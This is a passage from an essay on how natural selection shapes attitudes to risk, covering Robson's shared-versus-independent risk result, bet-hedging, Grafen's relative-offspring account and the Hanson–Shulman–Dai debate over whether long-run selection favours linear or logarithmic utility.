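The first half of the result is that in a fixed environment, where all risk is independent, the type with the highest expected offspring takes over. A type's expected offspring is the probability-weighted average of ψ(x), which is an expected utility with ψ as the utility function. The result is conditional on the population's survival because, as Robson notes in a later review, the population may start small enough to die out by chance.

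In the earlier foraging example, the number of offspring was the square root of the units of food. An even chance of 1 or 3.6 offspring is therefore an even chance of 1 or 12.96 units of food, which averages 6.98 units. The gamble averages 2.3 offspring, so the animal should take it over a sure 4 units, which would give it 2 offspring. But it should prefer any sure amount above 5.29 units to the gamble, because 5.29 units yield 2.3 offspring.

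Diminishing returns to food make the animal cautious here, and increasing returns would make it seek risk. An animal that needs six units of food to breed at all should prefer an even chance of nothing or eight units to a sure four. So the theorem doesn't imply that evolved creatures will always be cautious about food or money.

The second half of the result covers environments that vary at random. Robson proved that the type that takes over in them is strictly less averse to independent risk than to risk correlated across all individuals. Its choices among gambles no longer satisfy the expected utility theorem. It may even choose a gamble that is *first-order stochastically dominated*, meaning that some other gamble has at least as good a chance of producing at least any given number of offspring, and a better chance for some numbers.

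Small changes to the running example show how this can happen. Suppose one gamble gives 1 or 3.5 offspring with independent risk, and another gives 1 or 3.6 with shared risk, all at even odds. Anyone who looked only at their own prospects would take the second gamble, since it offers 3.6 offspring instead of 3.5 at the same odds. But a type that takes the first gamble multiplies by 2.25 per generation, while a type that takes the second multiplies by about 1.90 in the long run. After 100 generations, if the second gamble gives 3.6 offspring in half of them, the first type outnumbers the second by about 25 million to one.

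No utility function that rises with an individual's own offspring, whatever its curvature, can rank the two gambles this way, because ½·u(1) + ½·u(3.5) is less than ½·u(1) + ½·u(3.6) whenever u(3.6) exceeds u(3.5). The top and bottom rows of the table give an individual the same chances of the same numbers of offspring, so any function of its own offspring must value the two rows equally. Yet selection favours the gamble in the top row and the safe option in the bottom one. Economists have proposed ways of restoring a utility representation, such as letting u also depend on other individuals' offspring.

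Robson and Robalino stress that the model never departs from a selfish-gene perspective, so this is not concern for the group. A type's success is the number of its members. That number depends on how the members' outcomes are correlated, which the probabilities for a single member don't show.

### Zhang, Brennan and Lo's model

Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, used a similar calculation to argue that risk aversion could have evolved across very different species. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, a companion paper from the same year, lays out the model. Each individual lives for one period and chooses once between actions a and b, taking a with a fixed probability f. It then produces a random number of offspring and dies. Shared factors, such as weather, food supply or predator numbers, affect the results of both actions for everyone.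 Offspring inherit f, so we can compare how fast types with different values of f grow.

In the notation above, if action a yields a(s) offspring in state s and action b yields b(s), a large type's mean offspring is m(s) = f·a(s) + (1 − f)·b(s). Selection favours the f that maximises E[log m(s)]. If the risk is independent, this f also maximises expected offspring, and Zhang and colleagues find that risk neutrality emerges. If the risk is shared, risk aversion emerges, and the best f may lie strictly between 0 and 1.

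They also find that different environments lead to different utility functions. The middle rows of the table suggest why. As more of the risk becomes shared, variation between years reduces the gamblers' growth more, and the attitude that selection favours moves from linear towards logarithmic. Two species might therefore differ in risk aversion even if both were perfectly adapted.

Zhang and colleagues argue that because the model is simple, its implications apply across species, physiology and genetic origins. I think its simplicity supports a weaker conclusion. The model doesn't require a brain or learning, so it could apply to bacteria as well as people, but it also leaves out sex, age and the possibility of observing the environment before choosing. It shows that shared risk is *sufficient* to produce risk aversion, but it isn't evidence that shared risk caused the risk aversion observed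 in any particular animal, which might come from diminishing returns to food instead.

In the press release from MIT Sloan (2014), Lo describes this behaviour as a hedge against extinction. That fits cases in which a bad year can destroy a whole type. But in the running example, each gambler leaves one offspring even in a bad year, so the gamblers are never in danger of extinction. They become a smaller share of the population because they typically grow more slowly. Zhang comes closer to the general mechanism in the same release, saying that when risk is independent, "nature has already taken care of the hedging for us."

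### When generations overlap

All of these models have separate generations, and changing that assumption can change the result. Robson and Robalino describe a 2013 model by Robatto and Szentes in which births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that don't depend on age. Suppose a population grows at 1 per cent a day in one state of the environment and 3 per cent in the other, and spends half its time in each. It ends up the same size as one that grows at a steady 2 per cent. The shared risk doesn't slow growth, so selection is neutral towards it.

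The two models are compatible because their gambles are over different quantities. In the model with separate generations, the environment varies the factor by which the type multiplies, and the logarithm penalises that variation. In the continuous-time model, it varies the growth *rate*, which is already on a logarithmic scale. Newborns in this model also start reproducing at once, so growth compounds during a good spell.

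Robson and Samuelson (2019) studied populations in which fertility and mortality depend on age. They found that, under certain conditions, shared risk in fertility raises the growth rate above what average fertility would give at young ages, but lowers it at old ages. Shared risk in mortality raises growth at both young and old ages. According to Robson and Robalino, independent risk usually, but not always, does better than comparable shared risk once age matters. If all individuals reproduce at the same age, the continuous model behaves essentially like the one with separate generations.

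So natural selection does not always favour greater aversion to shared risk. The prediction follows directly for organisms like annual plants, where the whole type germinates, seeds and dies on the same schedule. For long-lived animals, it depends on which ages the risk affects and whether it affects births or deaths.

### Do people treat the two risks differently?

Robson and Robalino think theory alone cannot settle the question, and turn to an experiment that Robalino ran with the economist Ryan Oprea. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The subject earned a fixed sum per box if it missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25. Subjects who played alone stacked 19.5 on average, which is a typical degree of risk aversion for such experiments.

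Each subject also played one of three social versions. In the first, the subject's choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks, and one laser fired at all 31. In the second, the subject saw the heights that 30 others had chosen and chose only their own, and one laser again fired at all 31. The third was like the second except that the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so a shot that hit the others' stacks was more likely to miss the subject's. For any given number of boxes, the subject's chances of winning were the same in every version.

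Subjects took significantly less risk in the first two versions than they did alone. In the first, the difference was about as large as the difference between men and women. In the third, they took slightly more risk than alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The first version alone would prove little, because people may be cautious when they gamble with other people's money. The second rules out that explanation, because the subject's choice affected nobody else. The third makes imitation a less likely explanation, because subjects again saw what others had chosen but did not become more cautious. The results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which people care only about the probabilities of their own payoffs. They also go against the common-sense idea that losses are easier to bear in company, which would have led subjects to take more risk when everyone faced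 the same laser.

The link to evolution is less secure. People with a taste for doing better than others would show the same pattern, because they value winning more when others lose. That taste could have evolved for reasons unrelated to droughts or epidemics. The groups were also small. In the theory, correlation matters when it is with a large part of one's type, and sharing a risk with 30 people out of a large population has a negligible effect. Robson and Robalino suggest that selection might have produced a rule of thumb that also operates in small groups. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

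Behaviour outside the laboratory offers weaker support. Robson and Orr (2021) apply the theory to the equity premium puzzle, which is that people invest far less in stocks than their risk aversion in other settings implies. A crash hits most shareholders at once, so investors who especially dislike shared risk would hold fewer shares. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggested that a stronger dislike of shared risk might also explain why people seem more concerned about war, plague or ecological collapse than about car accidents and heart attacks.

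The effect can be large for catastrophes. Robson and Robalino consider a disaster that has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year and leaves only 3 per cent of the population alive. This adds about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death. If those deaths were independent, they would reduce the population's growth by about 1 per cent a year. Because they come all at once, they reduce long-run growth by about 3.5 per cent a year (0.01 × log 0.03 ≈ −0.035). Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that our ancestors suffered a comparable fall in numbers, from about 100,000 to about 1,000, a little less than a million years ago.

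McNamara, Dall and Houston propose in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* that selection of this kind explains why people react so strongly to rare events that kill many at once. They argue that this dread may be an adaptation to risks that could wipe out a large share of the carriers of a gene. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying for a year, which analyses suggest caused a substantial number of extra road deaths. On this account, the travellers were applying an old response to a risk it doesn't fit, because a plane crash doesn't threaten a large share of a gene's carriers in a country of hundreds of millions.

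A mismatch could also affect ordinary gambles. *To maximize or randomize?*, which reports an experiment where each player's outcome was independent of everyone else's, warns that people may be unable to tell shared from independent risks in daily decisions, even if both kinds shaped their preferences. They might then apply caution that evolved under shared risks, such as drought, to a private bet, where the theory recommends no more caution than diminishing returns justify. Oprea and Robalino's subjects had an unusual advantage because the screen showed them whose stacks the laser would hit.

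## Whether the selected behaviour still fits expected utility

Robson's result shows that when some risks are shared, the type that takes over ranks gambles in a way that no utility function of an individual's own offspring can match. This violates expected utility if the outcomes are an individual's own offspring, but the theory allows other outcomes, so the violation might disappear under another description. The types compared so far also made the same choice every time, and the best type in the running example does not.

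### Bet-hedging and coin-flipping

The choice was between 2 offspring for certain and a shared gamble on 1 or 3.6. The type that always plays safe multiplies by 2 per generation and the type that always gambles by about 1.90. Now suppose that each member of a third type tosses its own weighted coin and gambles with probability f. In a large population, a share f of the type gambles in every generation. The type averages 2 + 1.6f offspring in a good year and 2 − f in a bad one, so a good year and a bad year together multiply it by

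(2 + 1.6f)(2 − f) = 4 + 1.2f − 1.6f².

This is largest when f is 0.375. The type then averages 2.6 offspring in good years and 1.625 in bad ones, and its long-run growth rate is √4.225, or about 2.06. After 100 generations, 50 of them good, it has about 15 members for every safe player and about 3,000 for every constant gambler. The coin's odds don't have to be exact, because any f between 0 and 0.75 beats playing safe.

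Biologists call this bet-hedging. The type has fewer offspring on average (about 2.11, against 2.3 for the constant gamblers), but its growth varies less from year to year. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* distinguishes diversified bet-hedging, where members of one type do different things, from conservative bet-hedging, where each member plays safe. Playing safe counts as bet-hedging only if it lowers the individual's expected number of offspring. Otherwise it is the best choice for the individual, as when a forager turns down a risky meal because extra food brings few extra offspring.

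According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, the idea of bet-hedging began as an explanation of why some seeds of annual plants stay dormant while others germinate. Such variation is bet-hedging in this sense only if seeds with identical genomes behave at random, which is hard to distinguish in the field from the effect of genetic differences.

William Cooper and Robert Kaplan named the random version "adaptive coin-flipping" in 1982. *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) explains it with rabbits living on dark ground that snow covers in half of all winters. White rabbits triple in a snowy winter and stay at the same number in a snowless one, and dark rabbits do the reverse. Over ten winters, five of them snowy, an all-white or all-dark population multiplies by 243. A population that starts every winter half white and half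 dark doubles each winter, so it multiplies by 1,024.

Ordinary inheritance would not keep the population half white and half dark. If each colour bred true, a snowy winter would leave three white rabbits for every dark one, and the population would start the next winter unbalanced. Cooper proposes that genes set only the odds of each colour, and chance during development determines which colour a rabbit gets.

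The coins also have to be separate. If the gamblers in the running example based their choices on something they could all see, such as the colour of the evening sky, they would all gamble or all play safe. Gambling in 37.5 per cent of generations would then give a growth rate of about 1.96, which is worse than never gambling.

Individually, the coin-tossers seem irrational. An individual that wanted the most offspring on average would always gamble, and one with logarithmic utility would always play safe. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, point out that an agent that strictly prefers tossing the coin to either of the two options has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The expected utility of the toss is a weighted average of the utilities of the gamble (weight 0.375) and the safe option (weight 0.625), so it cannot exceed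 both.

Okasha notes that logarithmic utility gives the right ranking when all the risk is shared. But a type that hedges by having each member flip a private coin adds independent risks. It therefore always faces both kinds of risk, and the logarithm of one's own number of offspring no longer gives the right ranking.

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) uses the same mechanism to explain probability matching, in which people match their guesses to the odds. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, many people guess heads about 60 per cent of the time, although guessing heads every time would be right more often. In the paper's example, action a yields 3 offspring in the 60 per cent of years that are good and none in the rest, while action b yields none in good years and 3 in the rest. Always choosing a gives an individual 1.8 offspring on average, but the first bad year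 wipes out every individual that does so. The type that grows fastest chooses a exactly 60 per cent of the time, and it multiplies by about 1.53 per generation.

The exact match depends on the wrong action leaving no offspring. If it left 1, the best frequency would be 70 per cent. Brennan and Lo make the general point, and suggest that it may explain why experimenters find probability matching so inconsistently. I find this persuasive as an account of why randomising could evolve, but less so as an account of why people match probabilities in a laboratory, where the payoffs are small sums of money and one subject's bad guess has no connection with anyone else's.

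### Counting offspring relative to everyone else's

In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), the biologist Alan Grafen argues that the coin-tossers do maximise something. An offspring counts for more when there are few others. One offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of the next generation, while a thousand in a population of a million are only a thousandth of it. Grafen therefore divides an individual's number of offspring by the population average in the same year.

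To see why this works, let m(s) be the average number of offspring of the best possible type when the environment is in state s, and let r(s) be the average under some other way of choosing. Suppose that members of the best type switched to the other way in a small fraction ε of their choices. Their average would become m(s) + ε[r(s) − m(s)], and its logarithm would rise by about

ε[r(s)/m(s) − 1].

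If the expected value of this change were positive, the altered type would have a higher long-run growth rate than the best type, which is impossible. So the expected value of r(s)/m(s) is at most 1 for every alternative, and exactly 1 for the best type. Once the best type has taken over, m(s) is the population average, so its members maximise the expected value, under the true probabilities, of their own offspring divided by the average. This is an expected utility, with that ratio as u. The mathematics is in a 1995 paper by John McNamara, and Grafen supplied the interpretation.

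The running example supports this. The table gives the expected relative offspring of one gambler and of one safe player for different numbers of other gamblers.

| Share of population gambling | Population average (good year / bad year) | Gambler's expected relative offspring | Safe player's expected relative offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 / 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.40 / 1.75 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
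| 37.5% | 2.60 / 1.625 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.80 / 1.50 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 3.60 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Gambling is the better choice when fewer than 37.5 per cent of the population gamble, and playing safe is better when more do. At 37.5 per cent the two are equally good, so no individual gains by switching alone, which makes this split a Nash equilibrium. Curry (2001), in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, treats the choice as a game between individuals who care about how many offspring they have relative to the average, and shows that the game's only Nash equilibrium is the distribution of actions that selection favours.

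Orr (2007), in *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility*, asks where risk aversion comes from in the mathematics of natural selection. One possible answer is relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Suppose half the population gambles, all gamblers win or lose together, and safe players always have 2 offspring. In a good year a gambler has 3.6 offspring, but the average rises to 2.8, so its relative fitness is only 1.29. In a bad year it has 1 offspring and the average is 1.5, so its relative fitness is 0.67. Compared with a safe player, the gambler gains more offspring in a good year (1.6) than it loses in a bad one (1), but its relative fitness rises less above the average of 1 in a good year (0.29) than it falls below it in a bad one (0.33).

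The same calculation deals with Robson's paradox, in which selection favoured an independent gamble on 1 or 3.5 offspring over a shared gamble on 1 or 3.6. If types can mix the two gambles, the best type takes the shared one about one time in fifteen. The population then averages 2.34 offspring in good years and about 2.17 in bad ones, and both gambles give expected relative offspring of exactly 1. Measured in relative offspring, the shared gamble no longer dominates, because its winners always have 1.54 times the average (3.6/2.34), while half the winners of the independent gamble win in bad years and have 1.62 times the average.

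Grafen and Cooper disagree about whether this leaves unlucky individuals worse off. In a variant of Cooper's example, dark rabbits have only 2 offspring in snowless winters. White rabbits then average 2 offspring and dark ones 1.5, yet the best mixture is still a quarter dark. Over ten winters, a population with that mixture multiplies by 298, compared with 243 for an all-white population and 32 for an all-dark one. Cooper calls this "coin-flipping altruism", because the dark rabbits accept worse prospects for the good of the population. Grafen replies that they are no worse off by the measure that matters, which is offspring relative to the population average. That average is 1.25 in snowless winters and 2.5 in snowy ones, so a dark rabbit has relative offspring of 1.6 or 0.4 and a white one 0.8 or 1.2, which average 1 for both.

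I think that Grafen is right about the selection and that the word "altruism" is misleading here. The dark rabbits leave fewer offspring, but they leave them in years when each one makes up a larger share of the next generation.

Grafen also argues that bet-hedging poorly describes what any individual is doing, because variation in how many of its own offspring survive doesn't matter. Suppose a mother can lay ten eggs, each suited to either a wet year or a dry one, and eggs of the wrong kind die. If every mother lays five of each, every mother has five survivors. If every mother tosses a coin and lays ten of one kind, half have ten survivors and half have none. The second policy is far riskier for the mother, but in a large population both average five survivors per mother every year, so selection favours neither.

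### The price of the rescue

An individual's utility now depends on what others do. In the table, a gambler's own prospects are the same in every row, but the right choice changes with the number of other gamblers. An animal that literally followed this rule would have to know what the rest of the population was choosing and how well they would do in each kind of year. Heller and Nehama consider that implausible for most of our evolutionary past. Grafen's claim doesn't require such knowledge, because it is only that evolved animals behave *as if* they maximised relative offspring. Inherited odds of 37.5 per cent would be enough to produce this behaviour in an animal that knows nothing about its neighbours, as long as the gamble and the population stay the same.

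The proof also compares the best type with small departures from it. In the top row of the table, a gambler among safe players expects relative offspring of 1.15, yet a type that always gambles would lose to the safe players in the long run. A type that gambles occasionally can invade. Grafen therefore assumes that if mutations can produce two ways of choosing, they can also produce every random mixture of the two, which Grafen calls untrue but often reasonable. If only pure types are available, Robson's paradox returns in full.

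Even at the equilibrium, an individual maximising relative offspring has no reason to toss a coin. The gamble and the safe option have equal expected utility, so the individual would do just as well by always choosing one of them, although the type as a whole must mix the two.

Okasha compares the rescue to the trick of removing apparent irrationality by describing outcomes in more detail, as in the earlier treatment of regret as part of the prize in Allais's problem. But relative offspring is a single quantity, defined before anyone looks at the choices, and the utility function is the same for every gamble, so the description could fail to fit an animal's behaviour. I would therefore accept it as a genuine expected-utility description of what selection favours in a large population that can mix. It is much less convincing as a description of anything an animal cares about.

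### A population of different utility maximisers

The 37.5 per cent could arise without coin flips if individuals differed in how much they disliked risk. Heller and Nehama model this by assuming that everyone has the same genotype but that it produces different degrees of risk aversion in different individuals. Each individual then makes a definite choice, and the population as a whole hedges.

They consider a sure number of offspring, μ, against a gamble whose risk is shared. Nobody should gamble if μ is at least the gamble's ordinary average, and everyone should if μ is no more than its harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. For 1 or 3.6 offspring, the harmonic mean is about 1.57 and the ordinary average is 2.3. As the sure option falls from 2.3 to 1.57, the best share of gamblers rises from none to all. For a gamble with a low prize l, a high prize h and an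 average E, the share in between is

μ(E − μ) / [(h − μ)(μ − l)],

which comes to 2 × 0.3 / (1.6 × 1), or 37.5 per cent, when μ is 2.

In the best population, the boldest individual is risk-neutral and the most cautious values every gamble at its harmonic mean, which amounts to having the utility function −1/x. Both maximise expected utility, but everyone in between does not, because their degree of caution has to vary slightly from one gamble to another.

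A simpler population grows almost as fast as the ideal one. Economists often use a family of utility functions with one parameter, ρ, where 0 gives linear utility, 1 gives the logarithm and 2 gives −1/x. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices between a safe and a risky option. A population with ρ spread evenly between 0 and 2 lost only 0.14 per cent of the best possible growth rate, while one where everyone had logarithmic utility lost 2.1 per cent. In the running example, individuals with ρ below about 0.74 would gamble. They make up 37.1 per cent of the simpler population, close to the ideal 37.5 per cent.

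Heller and Nehama suspect that the burden of the extra brainpower the exact solution requires would outweigh the remaining 0.14 per cent, though they do not model that burden. They also cite life-insurance data in which about 80 per cent of people had a ρ between 0 and 2. These data fit the prediction only loosely, because they concern money, and diminishing returns to money would shift the whole range.

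Of the attempts to reconcile selection with expected utility, this one requires the least of the individual, who needs no information about the rest of the population. But the reconciliation is only partial, because the model assumes that every individual is risk-neutral about independent risk, whatever its attitude to shared risk. An individual that is cautious about shared risk would therefore value an independent gamble on 1 or 3.6 offspring at 2.3, and a shared gamble with the same outcomes and odds at less. If the outcomes are its own offspring, its choices fit expected utility within each kind of risk but violate it when gambles of both kinds are considered together. The model is also limited to one safe and one risky option in each generation.

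### Pessimistic probabilities

Okasha describes another way of restating the best type's behaviour, also due to McNamara. We can divide the probability of each state, rather than the number of offspring, by the population average in that state, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the running example, good years get a probability of 38 per cent and bad years 62 per cent. With these probabilities the gamble averages 2 offspring, the same as the safe option. The individual behaves as if it cares only about its own expected offspring but overestimates the probability of bad years.

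This looks like a family of theories economists developed to accommodate Allais's results, in which people weight outcomes by something other than their true probabilities. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, argue that selection should produce such weights. They begin with herders in the dry north of Kenya. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, but droughts kill more of the goats. One disastrous year can end a household, and no number of good years can make up for it. A household that keeps only goats therefore has a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting over the long term, compared with nearly 70 per cent for one with a mixed herd that is mostly camels.

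In Price and Jones's model, selection gives individuals separate value functions and probability weights. The value functions convert what an individual consumes into its likely fertility and survival. They cannot respond to changes in conditions over time, so the probability weights correct for these fluctuations. The weights follow rank-dependent utility, a theory in which the agent ranks outcomes from best to worst and finds, for each one, the probability θ of doing at least that well. The agent then replaces θ with w(θ), where w runs from 0 to 1, and weights each outcome by the increase in w when that outcome is added to the better ones. An agent is pessimistic if w(θ) is never greater than θ.

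With only two outcomes, the better one gets the weight w(½). If w(½) is 0.345, an agent with linear utility values the gamble on 1 or 3.6 at 0.345 × 3.6 + 0.655 × 1, or about 1.90. This equals the gamble's long-run growth rate when the risk is shared. Price and Jones compare three strategies with the same average fertility and find that the one that varies least has the highest fitness. The right degree of pessimism depends on the gambles the organism meets, but they conclude that some pessimism is best whatever gambles it meets.

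How much this counts against expected utility depends on an assumption in the model. Price and Jones don't let the value functions change shape in response to fluctuations, so only the probability weights can adjust. If the risk were entirely shared and individuals could not mix, a logarithmic utility function with undistorted probabilities would work equally well. Rank-dependent utility also cannot reproduce Robson's most striking result, because it depends only on an individual's own odds and economists designed it so that an agent never picks a dominated gamble. Such an agent would take the shared gamble on 1 or 3.6 over the independent one on 1 or 3.5, and its type would lose to one that chose the independent gamble.

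Fan, Tao and Li (2022) address Allais's problem directly in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*. In their model, a gamble affects only part of an individual's fitness. Selection favours the highest geometric mean when that part is large and the highest ordinary average when it is small. If only a tenth of each individual's offspring were at stake in the running example, gamblers would have 2.16 offspring in a good year and 1.9 in a bad one, and would outgrow the safe type.

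Fan and colleagues suggest that people have turned the size of this part into a degree of attention. Someone with $14,000 makes Allais's usual pair of choices if their attention is above 0.843 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the first problem and below it in the second. But if attention stays fixed, the rule is ordinary expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, which can't produce the Allais pattern. The explanation therefore requires attention to drop between two very similar questions, and Fan and colleagues infer this drop from the choices they are trying to explain.

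### Fluctuating rates, disasters and small populations

Whether the selected behaviour violates expected utility depends partly on how misfortune affects the population. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, let births and deaths happen continuously and separate two kinds of shared risk: environmental variation, such as a run of cold weather, which changes the rates of birth and death, and natural disasters, which cut the population instantly. Selection maximises the sum of two terms, one for each kind of risk.

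The term for environmental variation is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It is the same for shared and independent risks because varying growth rates average out over time. The term for disasters cannot be written as an expected utility, and it penalises shared risk more than independent risk.

Disasters are different, as an invented example shows. Suppose one strikes about once a century. On high ground, each individual has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving it. In caves, everyone survives in half of all disasters but only 10 per cent survive in the other half, so each individual has a 55 per cent chance. Disasters reduce the long-run growth of the high-ground type by about 0.7 per cent a year (0.01 × log 0.5) and that of the cave type by about 1.2 per cent (0.01 × ½ × log 0.1). Selection therefore favours the high ground, although each individual is more likely to survive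 in a cave. Robson's violation still occurs in continuous time, but only when losses are sudden.

All these results assume a very large population. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) drops that assumption and simulates organisms that come in two forms. One form multiplies fast in good conditions and dies fast in harsh ones, while the other does both slowly. Each parent passes on its odds of producing each form, and mutations occasionally change those odds. Growth is fastest when about 80 per cent of offspring are of the fast form, but extinction is least likely when almost none are.

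With a population capped at 100, the odds settled between these two values. As the researchers raised the cap, the odds approached the growth-maximising mixture. So in small populations the best type doesn't maximise expected relative offspring either, and a utility function that matched its choices would have to change with population size. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* (2025) makes the related point that the mixture with the highest geometric mean need not be the most likely to survive. One of its examples is a population that divides its offspring between a habitat with occasional catastrophes and a stable but poorer one. The geometric mean peaks when about 80 per cent go to the risky habitat, but the peak is so broad that a safer mixture grows almost as fast.

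### Okasha's assessment

Several authors have claimed that evolution provides a foundation for expected utility theory. Okasha thinks evolution is more closely connected to the theory's rivals. Allais had argued that people can refuse a gamble for two separate reasons, because extra money is worth less and less to them or because they dislike risk itself. Orthodox theory represents both with the curvature of the utility function. In evolution they are separate, since diminishing returns to food and shared risk can each favour caution without the other. McNamara's distorted probabilities have the same mathematical form as the decision weights in the rival theories. Okasha also cites experiments in which rats violated independence in broadly the same way as people.

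Okasha concludes that "no definitive answer emerges" on whether evolution will tend to produce expected-utility maximisers. Curry's argument shows that it could, by making creatures care about their relative number of offspring. Evolution has done something similar with families. Someone who cared only about their own payoff would betray a brother whenever that increased it, but selection has made people care about their relatives, so helping a brother can be both rational and good for their genes. However, a creature's relative number of offspring is much harder to keep track of than its brothers. If the best evolution can do is make creatures care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, Okasha expects them to violate expected utility.

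If a creature cannot tell shared risks from independent ones, perhaps because it cannot track the rest of the population, it cannot choose the dominated gamble as Robson describes, but selection can still lead it to violate expected utility. Suppose that a gamble is shared in half of all generations and independent in the other half, and the creature cannot tell which. Among types that don't mix, selection then favours the option with the highest value of ½E[log x] + ½log E[x], where x is the number of offspring. The first term is an expected utility, but adding the second, which is the logarithm of an average, makes the ranking violate the independence axiom for some gambles.

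I think this makes Okasha's expectation reasonable for creatures that evolved under a mixture of risks, though their departures from expected utility could be small, as they were in Heller and Nehama's simulations. These departures need not resemble the ones economists observe. Okasha leaves open whether the particular mistakes people make in problems like Allais's have any evolutionary rationale.

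## Linear or logarithmic: what long-run selection favours

Several writers have used these growth results to forecast what intelligent creatures will want after very long competition. Such a forecast must include the creatures' attitude to risk at the scale of whole lineages. In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman disagreed about which attitude to expect.

### Hanson and Shulman

Shulman argued in blog posts that competition would produce creatures whose utility is close to linear in their lineage's final share of reachable resources. Such a creature would value a 1 per cent chance of taking the whole solar system as much as an equal share in a peaceful division among a hundred lineages, so it would go to war if its chance of winning were 2 per cent.

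Hanson disagreed in the post *Evolved Desires* (5 December 2008), claiming that selection robustly produces logarithmic preferences over a lineage's success in the short term, so that evolved creatures are very cautious about risks that strike the whole lineage. The difference is large if, for example, a lineage that loses the war keeps a millionth of the resources. A logarithmic creature would then value the 1 per cent chance of everything only as much as about 1.15 millionths for certain, and would accept almost any peace.

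A later collection by Yudkowsky and Hanson reprints the post with comments by Shulman, Yudkowsky and Hanson. It leaves out the comments by Wei Dai, whom Hanson addresses as "Wei" on the blog. The comments are not individually dated.

Hanson had pointed Shulman to a proof by the economist Hans-Werner Sinn. Shulman replied that such proofs concern infinitely many trials, in which a lineage that keeps risking extinction is bound to die out. Because the universe that a lineage can reach is finite, Shulman thought selection would favour utility that is linear in success over a whole history. Hanson answered that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many events in the next trillion years that could end a lineage, so evolved creatures would have no reason to treat it differently from the others.

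Hanson also offered a formula. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the factors by which a lineage grows in each of N periods, and let U be a creature's utility for the lineage's final size. Then

U(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(r_N),

and for most functions U, Hanson claimed, the per-period utility u approaches the logarithm as N grows. A creature that cared linearly about its lineage's share of the universe in a trillion years would therefore act logarithmically today. If this were right, nobody would need to know what evolved creatures ultimately want in order to predict how they treat risk. Yudkowsky, after some initial doubts, accepted it for choices whose effects multiply.

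### Dai's 3,000 periods

Dai tested the formula on an asexual species whose members face the same choice in each of 3,000 periods. Option C gives 100 offspring for certain, and option R gives 1 or 1,000 with equal chance. Everyone who chooses R in a given period gets the same result, and the periods are independent. Logarithmic utility recommends C, because in base 10 the logarithm of 100 is 2, while R averages 1.5. Starting from one creature, the two policies lead to these populations:

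| | Always C | Always R |
|---|---|---|
| Expected final population | 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ | about 10⁸⁰⁹⁸ |
| Typical final population | 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ |

The expected population of R-choosers is 500.5³⁰⁰⁰, since the expected product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. Dai's close estimate, 500³⁰⁰⁰, counts only the history in which all 3,000 periods are good, which has a probability of 0.5³⁰⁰⁰ and a population of 1,000³⁰⁰⁰. More than 99.9 per cent of the expectation comes from histories with ten or fewer bad periods. In a typical history about 1,500 periods are bad, and the R-choosers' population ends up smaller than the C-choosers' by a factor of 10¹⁵⁰⁰. To finish ahead, the R-choosers need more than 2,000 good periods, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁷⁵.

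A creature whose utility is linear in its lineage's final size should still choose R every time. Its utility is also linear in each period's growth, however many periods there are. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that linear preferences were among those that converge to the logarithm, so the example refutes the formula as stated.

It also shows that "selected for" has two meanings. R-choosers are more numerous *on average* over all the ways the coins might fall, but C-choosers are *almost certain* to be more numerous in the history that actually occurs. A biologist who examined the survivors of one history would almost certainly find C-choosers, so the second meaning is the natural one for explaining the creatures that exist. The first might be more relevant if every history were real, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, because nearly all the creatures across those histories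 would then be R-choosers. Dai noted this complication and set it aside.

Dai accepted that evolution selects logarithmic utility in the near-certainty sense when all risk is shared. This supports Hanson's weaker claim, later in the thread, that "evolution need not select for creatures who maximize expected future descendants". Shulman's prediction that linear utility will "tend to win" is false of Dai's species in the near-certainty sense, although the linear creatures have the higher average.

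### What Sinn proved

Sinn (2003) gives an exact version of the near-certainty sense in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, the paper that Hanson cited. He calls a preference selectively dominant if, with a probability that approaches one over time, every population with a different preference becomes vanishingly small relative to the population that has it. Dai called this evolutionary dominance. This is stricter than finishing ahead, because a population could fall behind and still keep a fixed share of the total.

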